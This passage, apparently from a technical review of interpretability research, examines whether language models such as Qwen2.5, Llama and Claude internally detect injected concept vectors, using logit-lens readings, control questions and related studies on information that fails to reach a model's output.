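The researcher would need about 39,000 answers with an injection and as many without. If the baseline were really 0.15%, about 16,000 of each would be enough. A more typical test has 100 injected runs. A model with a P(yes) of 0.3% would answer "no" every time in 74% of such tests, and the researcher would probably conclude that it couldn't detect injections. With the document, the probabilities are 0.8% and 39.9%, and the formula gives only 13 answers per condition, though the approximation is poor for such small samples.

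Reading the logits avoids the problem because it shows shifts too small to change the most likely word. vgel and colleagues argue that these shifts are still effects of the injection, and they recommend the method for other experiments too. They also suggest that the 20% detection rate Lindsey measured in Claude may be a lower bound on the signal inside that model.

Some of Claude's failures may have occurred despite a high internal signal for "yes", but the Qwen results can't establish this because Lindsey tested Claude differently. He kept the steering on while Claude answered, injected at one layer at a time, and required the right concept as well as a "yes". Claude could therefore also fail by naming the wrong concept or producing nonsense. Only measurements inside Claude could show how many of the failures involved a high internal signal for "yes".

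### The signal across the layers

As the first section described, the probability of "yes" under the logit lens rises from about layer 48, peaks around layers 58 to 62 and drops sharply in the last two or three layers. This pattern was consistent across prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call the drop attenuation. In this sense, late-layer attenuation is a weakening of a signal over the last layers, as measured by a stated readout, which here is the logit-lens probability of "yes".

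They plotted this signal as a probability, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap between the runs with and without an injection disappears. Suppose that P(yes) with the document and an injection peaks at 99%. Its fall to 39.9% at the output is then a drop of 5 logits. The run without an injection ends at 0.8%, so the gap at the output is 4.4 logits. If P(yes) in that run were 45% at the layer where the other run peaks, the gap there would be 4.8 logits, and the last layers would preserve nearly all of it. They would mainly be subtracting the same amount from both runs, as in the invented example of the first section. If it were 1%, the gap would be 9.2 logits, and the last layers would remove more than half of it, so they would also be weakening the evidence of the injection.

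The last layer still has a large gap of about 4.4 logits, and the default prompt also leaves a small one, so the high reading at layer 60 does not mean that the information disappears before the output.

### Picking the concept from a list

The Qwen model could not name injected concepts freely, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it the numbered list described in the previous section. They put the list in five random orders for each trial and averaged the results. With the accurate description of the injection, the mutual information between injected and reported concepts was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, or 52% of the 3.17-bit maximum, and the worst reached 0.52 bits. These figures measure what the lens can recover at layer 62, because the signal peaks at layers 61 to 62 under most prompts and falls sharply in the last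 two layers. The model's actual answers contain less of this information.

The model's accuracy also varied widely between concepts, which an average in bits does not show. The previous section's figures for "programming" (99.7% correct) and "love" (39%) come from the prompt that combined the accurate description with the document. Under the same prompt, the model was right 95.6% of the time for "truth", 12% for "music", 10% for "fear", and less than 1% for "cats" and "bread". The average over all nine concepts is 30%, compared with 11% for guessing, but "programming" and "truth" contribute almost three quarters of it. Across all injected concepts, the model gave one of these two answers 75% of the time.

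The "cat" vector produced the strongest detection in vgel's post, with P(yes) above 50%. In the list experiment, which used a different prompt, the model with the document picked "cats" in only 0.4% of the trials where that was the right answer. A concept can therefore strongly affect the answer to "was anything injected?" even if the model can't select it from a list.

Identification also depends on the prompt. In an earlier version of the experiment, a prompt in poetic language raised identification of "death" from 6% to 75%. So a low score under one prompt doesn't show that the information was missing from the model.

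The late fall in mutual information is harder to explain by a general tendency to deny injections, because the calculation leaves out the answer "no injection". But a constant bias towards certain digits could still cause it. The list is in a different order each time, so a bias towards the digit 4 in the last layers would select a different concept in each version. The answers would then depend less on the injected concept, even if the logits still contained evidence for it. Subtracting each digit's average score before calculating the mutual information would show how much of the fall comes from this bias.

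### Twenty-four prompts

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues varied two parts of the prompt. They described the intervention in four ways:

- an accurate description of injecting a concept into the activations
- a false description, according to which the researcher had fine-tuned the model's weights
- a vague description, which says only that the researcher may make a concept "more salient"
- a poetic one about echoes and resonance, with no mechanism

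The experiment combined each description with one of six backgrounds. The first version had four: no document, the document on introspection in transformers, Latin filler, and a poetic text about salience. The latest version adds a cheerful text about gardening and a short history of introspection in human psychology. The gardening text tests whether any positive message helps, and the psychology text tests whether writing about introspection helps even if it doesn't mention AI.

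To compare the prompts, they used balanced accuracy, the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one. If "yes" and "no" are the only answers, this is

balanced accuracy = 50% + ½ × [P(yes with injection) − P(yes without injection)]

With the accurate description and no document, balanced accuracy is 50.1%, hardly better than guessing. Adding the document raises it to about 70%, and the best combination, the vague description with Latin filler, reaches 84%. Balanced accuracy predicts how often sampled answers would be right. It doesn't measure how well the logits separate the two cases, so even a perfectly consistent shift from 0.2% to 0.3% would score about 50%.

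Some of the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model benefits from understanding the experiment correctly. The document improved accuracy by about 20 points under the accurate description and by 32 points under the false one. The vague description worked well with every background, with accuracy ranging from 68% with no document to 84% with filler. Under the accurate description, the filler had little effect, and the poetic text reduced accuracy. The poetic text raised P(yes) to 47% without an injection, and adding an injection lowered P(yes).

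The vague prompt's high scores call for some caution because it asks a different question. The accurate prompt asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, while the vague prompt asks whether some concept seems particularly salient "right now". As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge, a model could answer the vague question correctly because the concept is still active, without having detected any interference. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the injection still affects the model, but weaker evidence that the model detected it.

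The best prompts for detection were not the best for identification. The highest mutual information, 1.66 bits, came from combining the poetic description with the history of human introspection. Across all prompts, identification correlated with the sensitivity of detection (r = 0.68). But sensitivity ignores false positives, so a prompt that makes the model say "yes" in nearly every run also has high sensitivity. The correlation therefore shows that prompts that encourage "yes" under injection tend to make the concept easier to recover, but not that the two abilities share a mechanism, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer only as a possibility.

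Claude's answers also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

Qwen's default denial may be specific to this protocol. A personal blog post, *The Introspection Gap*, reports a net detection score of +58.5% for the 32-billion-parameter Coder model on another introspection task, compared with −48.8% for the general Instruct model of the same size. Changing one prompt raised another variant's score from +20% to +39%. These results are informal and may not be comparable with the paper's probabilities, but they are a reason not to treat 0.3% as a fixed property of the model.

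### Two larger models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 24 prompts on Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, using three seeds per concept. The table compares the three models.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 64 | 80 | 80 |
| Layers injected | 21–42 | 26–53 | 26–53 |
| Balanced accuracy, accurate description, no document | 50.1% | 55% | 75.2% |
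| The same with the document on introspection | 70% | 88.6% | 37.9% |
| Highest mutual information | 1.66 bits | 1.19 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Layer where identification peaks | 61–62 | 78 | 78 |
| Correlation of identification with sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

When given a document, Qwen2.5-72B detected injections better than the smaller model, but the document's content seemed to matter little. With the accurate description, all five texts gave results between 79% and 94%. The best result, 96.6%, came from combining the false description with the poetic text. So for this model, the document on introspection can't have helped mainly because of what it explains about transformers.

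Llama responded in the opposite way. It detected injections well with no document, as an injection raised P(yes) by 50.5 percentage points. With the document on introspection, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because P(yes) without an injection rose to 97%. The formula for balanced accuracy gives P(yes) with an injection as 2 × 37.9% − 3% ≈ 73%. The model thus answered "yes" in most runs of both kinds, but less often with an injection.

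An accuracy below 50% can be as informative as one above it. Someone who knew about the reversal could reverse each of Llama's answers and be right about 62% of the time. The injection lowered "yes" by about 2.5 logits, again calculated from the averages. The model's output still depended on the injection, but in the opposite direction, so "yes" could no longer be read as detection. A reported detection rate therefore needs to be accompanied by the sign of the shift as well as the false positive rate.

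The correlation between identification and sensitivity in the smaller model did not replicate in either larger model, where it was small and well within what chance could produce. This weakens the case for a common mechanism. In all three models, however, identification fell near the end, after peaking at layer 78 of 80 in the larger two and at about layer 62 of 64 in the smaller one. The drop is therefore similar across two model families that react very differently to the prompts.

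Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test what causes the drop in any of the three models. They did not identify the components responsible, remove those components' contributions to see whether "yes" would then reach the output, or use activation patching. They name post-training, pretraining and the unfamiliarity of the question as possible causes.

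## Checking that the signal is not an artefact

Injecting a concept changes everything the model computes afterwards, so a rise in "yes" does not by itself show that the model has detected anything. The injection might make "yes" more likely whatever the question, or reduce the model's confidence in every answer. It might also produce a general signal that something is unusual, with no information about the concept, or a signal that an odd prompt would produce just as easily. Researchers have tested all four explanations, though mostly on different models.

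### A push towards "yes"

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated their injections on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B but replaced the question about the injections with 34 unrelated ones. The table shows the largest change in P(yes) they found across all background texts when they used the accurate description of the experiment.

| Type of question | Number | Example | P(yes) without injection | Largest change |
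|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly "no" | 16 | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | about 0% | under 0.2 points |
| Clearly "yes" | 8 | Is the Earth a planet? | about 100% | under 0.2 points |
| Ambiguous | 6 | Is a calzone a pizza? | about 50% | 8.0 points |
| Confusing | 4 | Do snakes have eyelids? | unreliable | 25.8 points |
| About the injection | 1 | Do you detect an injected thought? | 0.8% (with the document) | 39.1 points |

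The correct answer to the confusing questions is "no", but the model often gets them wrong. With several background texts, the answers to these questions shifted more than the answer to the question about the injection. There are only four confusing questions, so a single answer changing from "no" to "yes" would account for nearly all of the 25.8 points.

The tiny changes on factual questions are weaker evidence than they seem. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post from 2026, explains that a probability near 0% or 100% barely moves even when the logits move a lot. The push of about 4.4 logits that the question about the injection received with the document would take a question

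- from 0.001% to 0.08%
- from 0.8% to about 40%
- from 50% to 98.8%.

A factual question whose probability of "yes" starts below about 0.0025% could therefore receive the full push and still move by less than 0.2 percentage points. Questions whose answer is clearly "yes" don't help either, because their probability of "yes" has no room to rise.

The ambiguous questions are more informative. A push of 4.4 logits would have moved them from 50% to almost 99%, but they moved by at most 8 points, or about 0.3 logits. This is good evidence against a uniform push if each question starts near 50%. If three started near 0% and three near 100%, their average would also be 50%, but they would have the same problem as the factual questions.

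Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same length. Over 16 prompts, nine concepts and ten seeds, the concept vectors raised P(yes) by an average of 21.1 points, and the random vectors by 0.24. Comparing probabilities is fair here because both kinds of vector act on the same question with the same starting probability. The one exception was the prompt that combined the vague description with the poetic text, where random vectors raised P(yes) by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1.

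Two vectors of equal length may disturb the model to different degrees. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction the model uses, so it may have little effect on later layers. The experiment shows that not every change of this size makes "yes" more likely, but not that the change has to represent a concept. A vector for a writing style, for example, might have the same effect.

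In a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, a push towards "yes" explains the whole effect. Hahami and colleagues steered the model only while it read one sentence and then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They measured the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" for 40 combinations of layer and strength. The strongest injection at the first layer raised this difference by 3.19 logits. After adjusting for the model's initial preference for "no", they found a detection accuracy of 97.3%. But the same injection raised the difference by 3.22 logits on factual questions whose answer is "no". Across the 40 combinations, the shifts on the two types of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of 0.01 logits.

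Factual questions differ from the question about the injection in both subject and form, so Lederman and Mahowald kept the form of the experiment and changed its subject. They told Qwen3-235B, a 235-billion-parameter model, that in half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands. When they injected an unrelated concept at layer 30 at the highest strength, the model answered 29% of the time that it could feel its hands. In a similar test, it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, a claim it always denied without an injection. It reported injected thoughts more often, in roughly 30% to 60% of trials at comparable settings, but a considerable share of those reports may come from a general tendency to accept strange claims.

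Lederman and Mahowald also showed the model a transcript and asked whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, injecting a concept into the model reading the transcript made it say "yes" about as often as when the question was about itself. It had no evidence about the other model, so these answers can't be detections. At some early layers, "yes" was much more common when the question was about the model itself. Lederman and Mahowald at first took this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states. But the transcript prompt was much longer, and when they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, the gap largely disappeared. They have since lost confidence in their interpretation. None of the control questions for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is as close to the original question as the one about another model.

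Asking a question with several possible answers, none of them "yes", prevents a general push towards "yes" from producing the right answer. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences and injected a concept into one of them. They wrote the beginning of the model's answer up to the word "SENTENCE", so that the model only had to supply the number. They injected the concept into each of the ten sentences in turn to cancel out any preference for particular numbers. The model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In another test, they made a stronger injection into one of two sentences than into the other, and the model identified the sentence with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

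Both abilities depended on injecting early. The 88% came from an injection at layer 2, and for injections from layer 11 onwards the model did no better than chance at finding the sentence. Still, the model could often locate an injection even though its "yes" answers were no evidence of one, so a model that fails the yes-or-no test may still have usable information about an injection. A push towards "yes" also can't explain correct answers in the list experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, because the model had to pick the injected concept by number.

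### A loss of confidence

The factual questions in Hahami and colleagues' test all had the answer "no". A model that became less sure of everything would also have moved towards "yes" on them. *Introspection or entropy?* proposes that injections have this effect, and that they shrink the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no" whichever is ahead. In its simplest form, with d again standing for "yes" minus "no", the proposal is

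d with injection = k × d without injection, where k lies between 0 and 1

If k is ½, a question that starts at −8 moves to −4, one at −2 moves to −1, and one at 0 stays there. A question at +8 moves to +4, which is towards "no". The ambiguous questions from the Qwen experiment can't rule out this effect, because they start at 50%, where the model has no confidence to lose.

The post tests 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts, each injected at seven depths and five strengths. For each model, it subtracts the shift on factual questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", from the shift on "Did you detect an injected thought?". The mean difference was +0.013 logits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. On average, injection shifted answers to the detection question about as much as answers to the factual ones.

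Individual models differed widely, however. The difference was +4.14 logits for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and +3.27 for a Llama model with 3 billion, but −2.79 for OLMo-7B and −2.83 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which may not be the Coder version. Four values this far from zero among 14 models make the average uncertain by at least one logit in either direction. The narrow interval must therefore describe the variation between injections, and it is of little use for predicting the result for a fifteenth model. The average of zero shows that a "yes" to the detection question is not, on its own, evidence of detection, but some models may still respond to that question specifically.

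The starting point predicted the shifts much better. Questions with a strong initial "no" moved furthest towards "yes", and those near zero moved little. To check that this was not just a push towards "yes", the author reversed the questions, asking "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial (no injection)?". Several models then moved towards "no" on the factual questions, as expected if they were losing confidence. Other models did not fit this explanation, including a small Gemma model that moved towards "yes" on both kinds of question and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that became more likely to say that an injected trial was a control. The gaps also shrink when all questions are plotted by their starting point, but the post describes this experiment as noisy.

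One of the researchers behind the Qwen experiment commented below the post that its test left the steering on while the model was answering, whereas theirs switched it off before the question. The researcher argues that steering adds a lot of noise unrelated to the concept, and that this almost certainly causes the uncertainty. This is plausible, but confirming it would require rerunning the test on the same 14 models with the steering switched off before the question.

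The Qwen results are hard to explain as a loss of confidence alone. Without the document, the difference between "yes" and "no" starts at about −6.2 logits and rises by 0.4. With the document, it starts closer to zero, at −4.8, and rises by 4.4. If injection always shrank the gap by the same proportion, the rise should be larger without the document.

A loss of confidence also can't raise P(yes) above 50%. With the document, Qwen2.5-72B reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which requires a P(yes) of at least 77% with an injection and at most 23% without one. The injection must therefore have made the model favour "yes". For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the accurate description and the document raised P(yes) to only 39.9%, which a loss of confidence could explain. The vague prompt worked best for that model, with a balanced accuracy of 84%, which requires a P(yes) of at least 68% with an injection.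 But results from the vague prompt are weaker evidence of detection.

*Introspection or entropy?* also tests whether the answer depends on which concept was injected. The prompt asked whether a thought about, say, "oceans" had been injected, while the injected vector represented either oceans or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". A model with access to the content should be more likely to say "yes" when the two match. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

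### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald reach a similar conclusion from a much larger experiment. They argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that a model can detect that something unusual has happened without reliable access to what it was. They took the 50 concepts from Lindsey's original experiment, added 771 common nouns, and injected each at several layers and strengths.

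| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injected trials | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Detection rate, lowest to highest layer average | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Correct identification, lowest to highest layer average | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of "apple" among wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The rates leave out garbled and irrelevant answers, and 30 or 50 trials without an injection are too few to rule out a low false positive rate.

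When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. This may be partly because "apple" is a default word for Qwen, which gave it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. But on the injection prompt without an injection, the probability of "apple" never exceeded 0.014% at any layer. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, even though Llama gave it a probability of only 0.01% when asked to name a word. The two models' other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the models had access to the content, their wrong guesses would be related to the injected concept.

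The grading weakens this argument. The grading model had instructions to be very lenient and count any related word as correct, so "weather" would pass for "lightning". This removed related guesses from the wrong ones before the analysis began. The low rates of correct identification are better evidence, because they stay low even under lenient grading.

Three further experiments tested whether detection and identification can come apart.

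- **Priming.** Before the question, the researchers made the model say the injected concept, for example "Bread." instead of "Ok." This improved identification more than detection. The largest gains in Qwen were 17.7 and 11.4 percentage points. The word alone caused no false positives.
- **Stopping the steering.** When steering ended with the question instead of continuing through the answer, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed. For injections at layer 50 and above, it named the concept much less often.
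- **Timing.** Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answer. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35.

Together, these results suggest that the model often names the right concept only because continued steering eventually pushes the word into its answer. In the second experiment, however, stopping the steering for injections at layers 20 to 40 made no significant difference to how often the model named the concept. Some information about the concept must therefore have survived in those trials, although the steering was still on while the model read the question.

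Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which their models denied an injection. The ratio of P(yes) to P(no) still rose in the middle layers, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and fell again in the late layers. But an appendix to the paper gives a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹² for these trials, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two other models show the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with a strong "yes" in the middle layers and a "no" at the output.

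They then applied the lens to 20 ordinary questions whose answer is "no", such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. At most layers, injection left the ratio unchanged or lowered it, whereas a general push towards "yes" or a loss of confidence would have raised it. This is the most direct evidence that a high "yes" in the middle layers is specific to the question about the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report results for their control questions only at the output, so there is no similar check of the lens readings for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

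Injection rarely changed Qwen's output on these 20 questions. Among the questions it normally answered "no", the main exception was whether it had a special interest in fruits. Under injection, it answered "yes" to that question 22.7% of the time, which Lederman and Mahowald connect with its preference for "apple".

The list experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues indicates that a model can detect which concept was injected, as well as that something was injected. The model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, and the mutual information between injected and reported concepts was at least 0.52 bits with every prompt. A signal with no information about the concept couldn't have helped it choose. A tendency to produce words related to the concept can't explain the result either, because the model answers with a number, and the concept each number refers to changes with the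 order of the list.

The two findings are compatible, however. The yes-or-no answer could come from an alarm signal that carries no information about the concept, while the concept remains in the stored keys and values and separately affects the choice of number. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that this combination could produce all their results.

### Altered activations or an odd prompt

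An alarm of this kind might not be specific to injections. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that most experiments contain only injected and untouched trials. In those experiments, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which one a model is responding to.

In a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", nothing is injected, but the prompt begins with a long series of statements that the model is obsessed with a concept and must mention it in every reply. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection in untouched trials and detected many of the real ones. But they also reported injections in the gaslight trials. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection far more often in gaslight trials (48.5%) than in injected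 trials (10.9%).

A model given only these two options can understandably mislabel the strange prompt as an injected thought. Singh and colleagues therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B responded to one wording of this task.

| What actually happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
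| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

In this version, the model was fairly sensitive to injections but could hardly tell where a disturbance came from. It reported a disturbance of either kind in 78% of injected trials, compared with 45% of trials with a manipulated prompt and 34% of untouched ones. But in injected trials, it chose the right cause barely more often than the wrong one, and it answered "prompt manipulation" more often after an injection than after a manipulated prompt. With another wording, it performed near chance and mostly answered "injection".

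These results limit what we can infer from a "yes", but they don't make the signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B an artefact. In that experiment the text is the same whether or not the activations are altered, so a "yes" that signals a change can only be a response to the altered activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that a manipulated prompt also changes a model's internal state, so a model may have access to the change and be confused only about its source. They haven't tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can tell a manipulated prompt from altered activations.

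Singh and colleagues also judged the models by their answers. The late layers could have suppressed a distinction between the two causes, just as they suppress "yes" in the Qwen experiment, and only reading the earlier layers could rule this out. A different prompt might also improve the answers. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' two-option test, but it detected injections well in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment when the prompt included a document.

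A signal can also appear to come from a model's internal state when the text alone is enough to predict it. Singh and colleagues found this problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the models' word vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models or better. When Singh and colleagues computed the labels from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

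### Which controls each study passes

Researchers need several controls before they can claim that a model carries a hidden signal of an injection. The text must be the same with and without the injection, and the steering should end before the question. Measured in logits, the effect should be larger on the question about the injection than on other questions, including ones whose answer is "yes" and strange ones, such as whether the model can feel its hands. Random vectors should not reproduce the effect, and the information should also show up in a choice that a push towards "yes" can't influence. If the claim is about the middle layers, researchers need to take the control readings there too. To make the stronger claim that the model recognises an injection as such, they must also show that it can distinguish an injection from a strange prompt.

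No study passes all of these controls.

| Study | Steering ends before the question | Larger effect than on control questions | Larger effect than random vectors | Reveals the concept or its location | Distinguishes injections from strange prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Yes | With some prompts, measured in probabilities | Yes | Yes, for some concepts | Not tested |
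| Hahami and colleagues | Yes | No | Not tested | Yes, the location, for early injections | Not tested |
| *Introspection or entropy?* | No | Not on average, but in some models | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Lederman and Mahowald | No | Yes at some layers, and under the logit lens | Not tested | Rarely | Not tested |
| Singh and colleagues | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not scored | No |

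## Information that does not reach the answer in other tasks

An injected concept is an unusual kind of information, and a model has probably had little practice answering questions about it. In more ordinary tasks, the information comes from the training data or the prompt, and researchers know the correct answer. Even in these tasks, a model often contains the correct information but answers incorrectly, for reasons that vary by task.

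### Misleading examples

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested what happens when the examples are mislabeled. They gave models up to 40 short texts with labels, followed by a new text to classify. The labels were either all correct or consistently swapped, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". The experiment covered 14 datasets and 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters.

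With 40 examples, wrong labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, by 28 percentage points. Accuracy measured with the logit lens was similar for correct and wrong labels up to about layer 13, then kept rising with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. On all but one dataset, GPT-J was more accurate at layer 16 than at its output.

To find the cause, Halawi and colleagues removed different parts of GPT-J after layer 16. Removing everything after that layer gives the same result as applying the logit lens there.

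| Parts removed after layer 16 | Accuracy with wrong labels | Accuracy with correct labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% | 28.1 |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% | 16.9 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 38.0% | 65.8% | 27.9 |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% | 16.3 |

Removing the late attention heads restored about 10 points, as much as removing everything, while removing the feed-forward blocks changed almost nothing. But the late heads don't account for the whole 28-point gap, because 16 points of it are already present at layer 16. The effect also varies between models. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.1%, within the sampling error.

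A constant bias towards one label can't explain the fall in accuracy on tasks with two labels. In these tasks, an answer counts as correct if the true label's probability is higher than that label's median over the dataset. If the late layers shifted every text towards "negative" by the same amount, the median would shift too and accuracy would stay the same. The late layers must therefore affect some texts differently from others. No one has ruled out a constant bias in this way for the fall of "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

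Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier texts from the same class as the new one. They set to zero the outputs of the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, with little loss of accuracy on correct examples. Removing five random heads hardly reduced the gap. When only half of the labels were wrong, removing the chosen heads reduced the gap by an average of 15%, and on some datasets the gap grew.

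The chosen heads directly favour the wrong label. When the researchers applied the unembedding to each head's output, the wrong label's logit was on average 6.5 higher than the correct label's. For random heads, the difference was −0.04. Because the researchers normalised each output separately, these figures show which label the heads favour, but not how large their effect is inside the model.

This is the clearest case in this section of a model reading out information and then outweighing it. The middle layers favour the correct label, but later heads add more to the wrong one. It is debatable whether the result is a mistake, because a model that continues a consistent pattern is following its examples. But the middle layers do seem to use the meaning of the labels. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset, lens accuracy with wrong examples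 no longer rose above chance.

### Correct concepts in the wrong language

A model can also find the right concept but fail to express it in the requested language. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking two models with 8 billion parameters, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, to translate 400 individual words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, a total of 108 language pairs. At each of the last ten layers, they used the logit lens to see which word the model favoured and whether it was a correct translation into any language.

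In a successful translation into French, the middle layers favour a correct word in English or another widely used language. The French word replaces it over roughly the last four layers. More than 91% of all correct final answers had appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the target. In translations into Marathi, the correct word in the other language fades in the same way, but the correct Marathi word usually doesn't replace it.

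To measure how often this happens, Bafna and colleagues calculated the share of failures that arise after the model has found the concept:

share due to translation = (words correct at some earlier layer − words correct at the output) / words wrong at the output

"Correct at some earlier layer" means correct in any language except the source. Suppose a model finds the right concept for 75 of 100 words but translates only 35 of those 75 correctly. It then fails on 65 words, and 40 of them (62%) are translation failures.

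Translation caused more than half of the failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya-23 and in 78% for Llama 3.1. Llama's highest share was 91.1%, from Spanish into Marathi. Translation mattered less when the model failed to find the concept behind the source word, as Aya-23 did for 74% of the Telugu words it had to translate into Cebuano.

The method may overstate the share of failures due to translation for some source languages. The Spanish word for cat, "gato", is also the Portuguese word, so a layer that only copies the input would count as having found the concept. Telugu has its own script, so such accidental matches are unlikely. When Llama translated from Telugu, translation still accounted for an average of 52% of its failures, compared with 68% from Spanish, so the effect doesn't depend on copying.

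The lens alone can't show which kind of failure this is. The concept may still be in the last vector in a form that the unembedding can't convert into a Marathi word, which would make it present but not read out. Or it may have been lost when the model moved away from the English word. A probe for the concept at the last layer could distinguish these cases. In a test on four language pairs, Llama 3.1 70B found about as many concepts as the 8-billion-parameter version but translated more of them correctly, which suggests that the difficulty lies in converting the concept into a word.

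An English word that is prominent a few layers before the end also fades when the model answers correctly in French. A late fall in a word's lens probability can therefore be a normal step in producing an answer. It doesn't by itself show that the model has suppressed anything, including in the Qwen injection results.

### Facts in long texts

Language models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the models fail to find this information or find it but don't use it. One task gave the model 100 pairs of random 128-bit identifiers and asked which identifier was paired with a given one. The other gave it 30 documents and a question whose answer was in only one of them.

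For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the position of the needed pair or document from the vector at the last token of the prompt. They tested the probe on pairs and documents that were not in its training data. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

In the identifier task, the probe located the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model answered incorrectly. Its accuracy reached 100% at layer 13, compared with 1% for guessing. In the document task, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's answers, wherever the needed document appeared.

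The two accuracies measure different things, however. The probe only has to choose one of 100 positions, while the model has to reproduce a long random identifier. A model that has located a pair could still fail to retrieve its contents. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document differs from being able to use it. The difference between the accuracies therefore does not measure how much usable information the model fails to use.

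The probe remained accurate in later layers when the document was at the start or end of the prompt, but when the document was in the middle, the probe needed more layers to reach its best accuracy and then became less accurate. The model may not have lost anything it needed, because once attention has begun to retrieve the document's contents, the model no longer needs the last position to record where the document was.

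With 35 to 50 documents, the model answered correctly less often when the probe could locate the document only in later layers. Perhaps the information arrives too late for the remaining layers to use it. Or something else about documents in the middle may make them both harder to use and harder to locate in early layers. To test the first explanation, researchers would have to make the location available earlier, for example by activation patching, and see whether the answers improve.

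In the failed cases, the location of the needed fact is present, but the model doesn't turn it into the right answer. This is closest to information that is not read out. But the experiment doesn't show whether the document's contents ever reach the last position, so the fact itself could be missing there.

### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't produce

Other information comes from training and never appears in the prompt. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured whether models have more factual knowledge than their outputs express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they combine every correct answer with every incorrect one and count the pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

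K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The result depends on how answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it generates an answer or calls it correct when asked to check it. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the vector the model computes after processing the question and a candidate answer.

The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored candidate answers when asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

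| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
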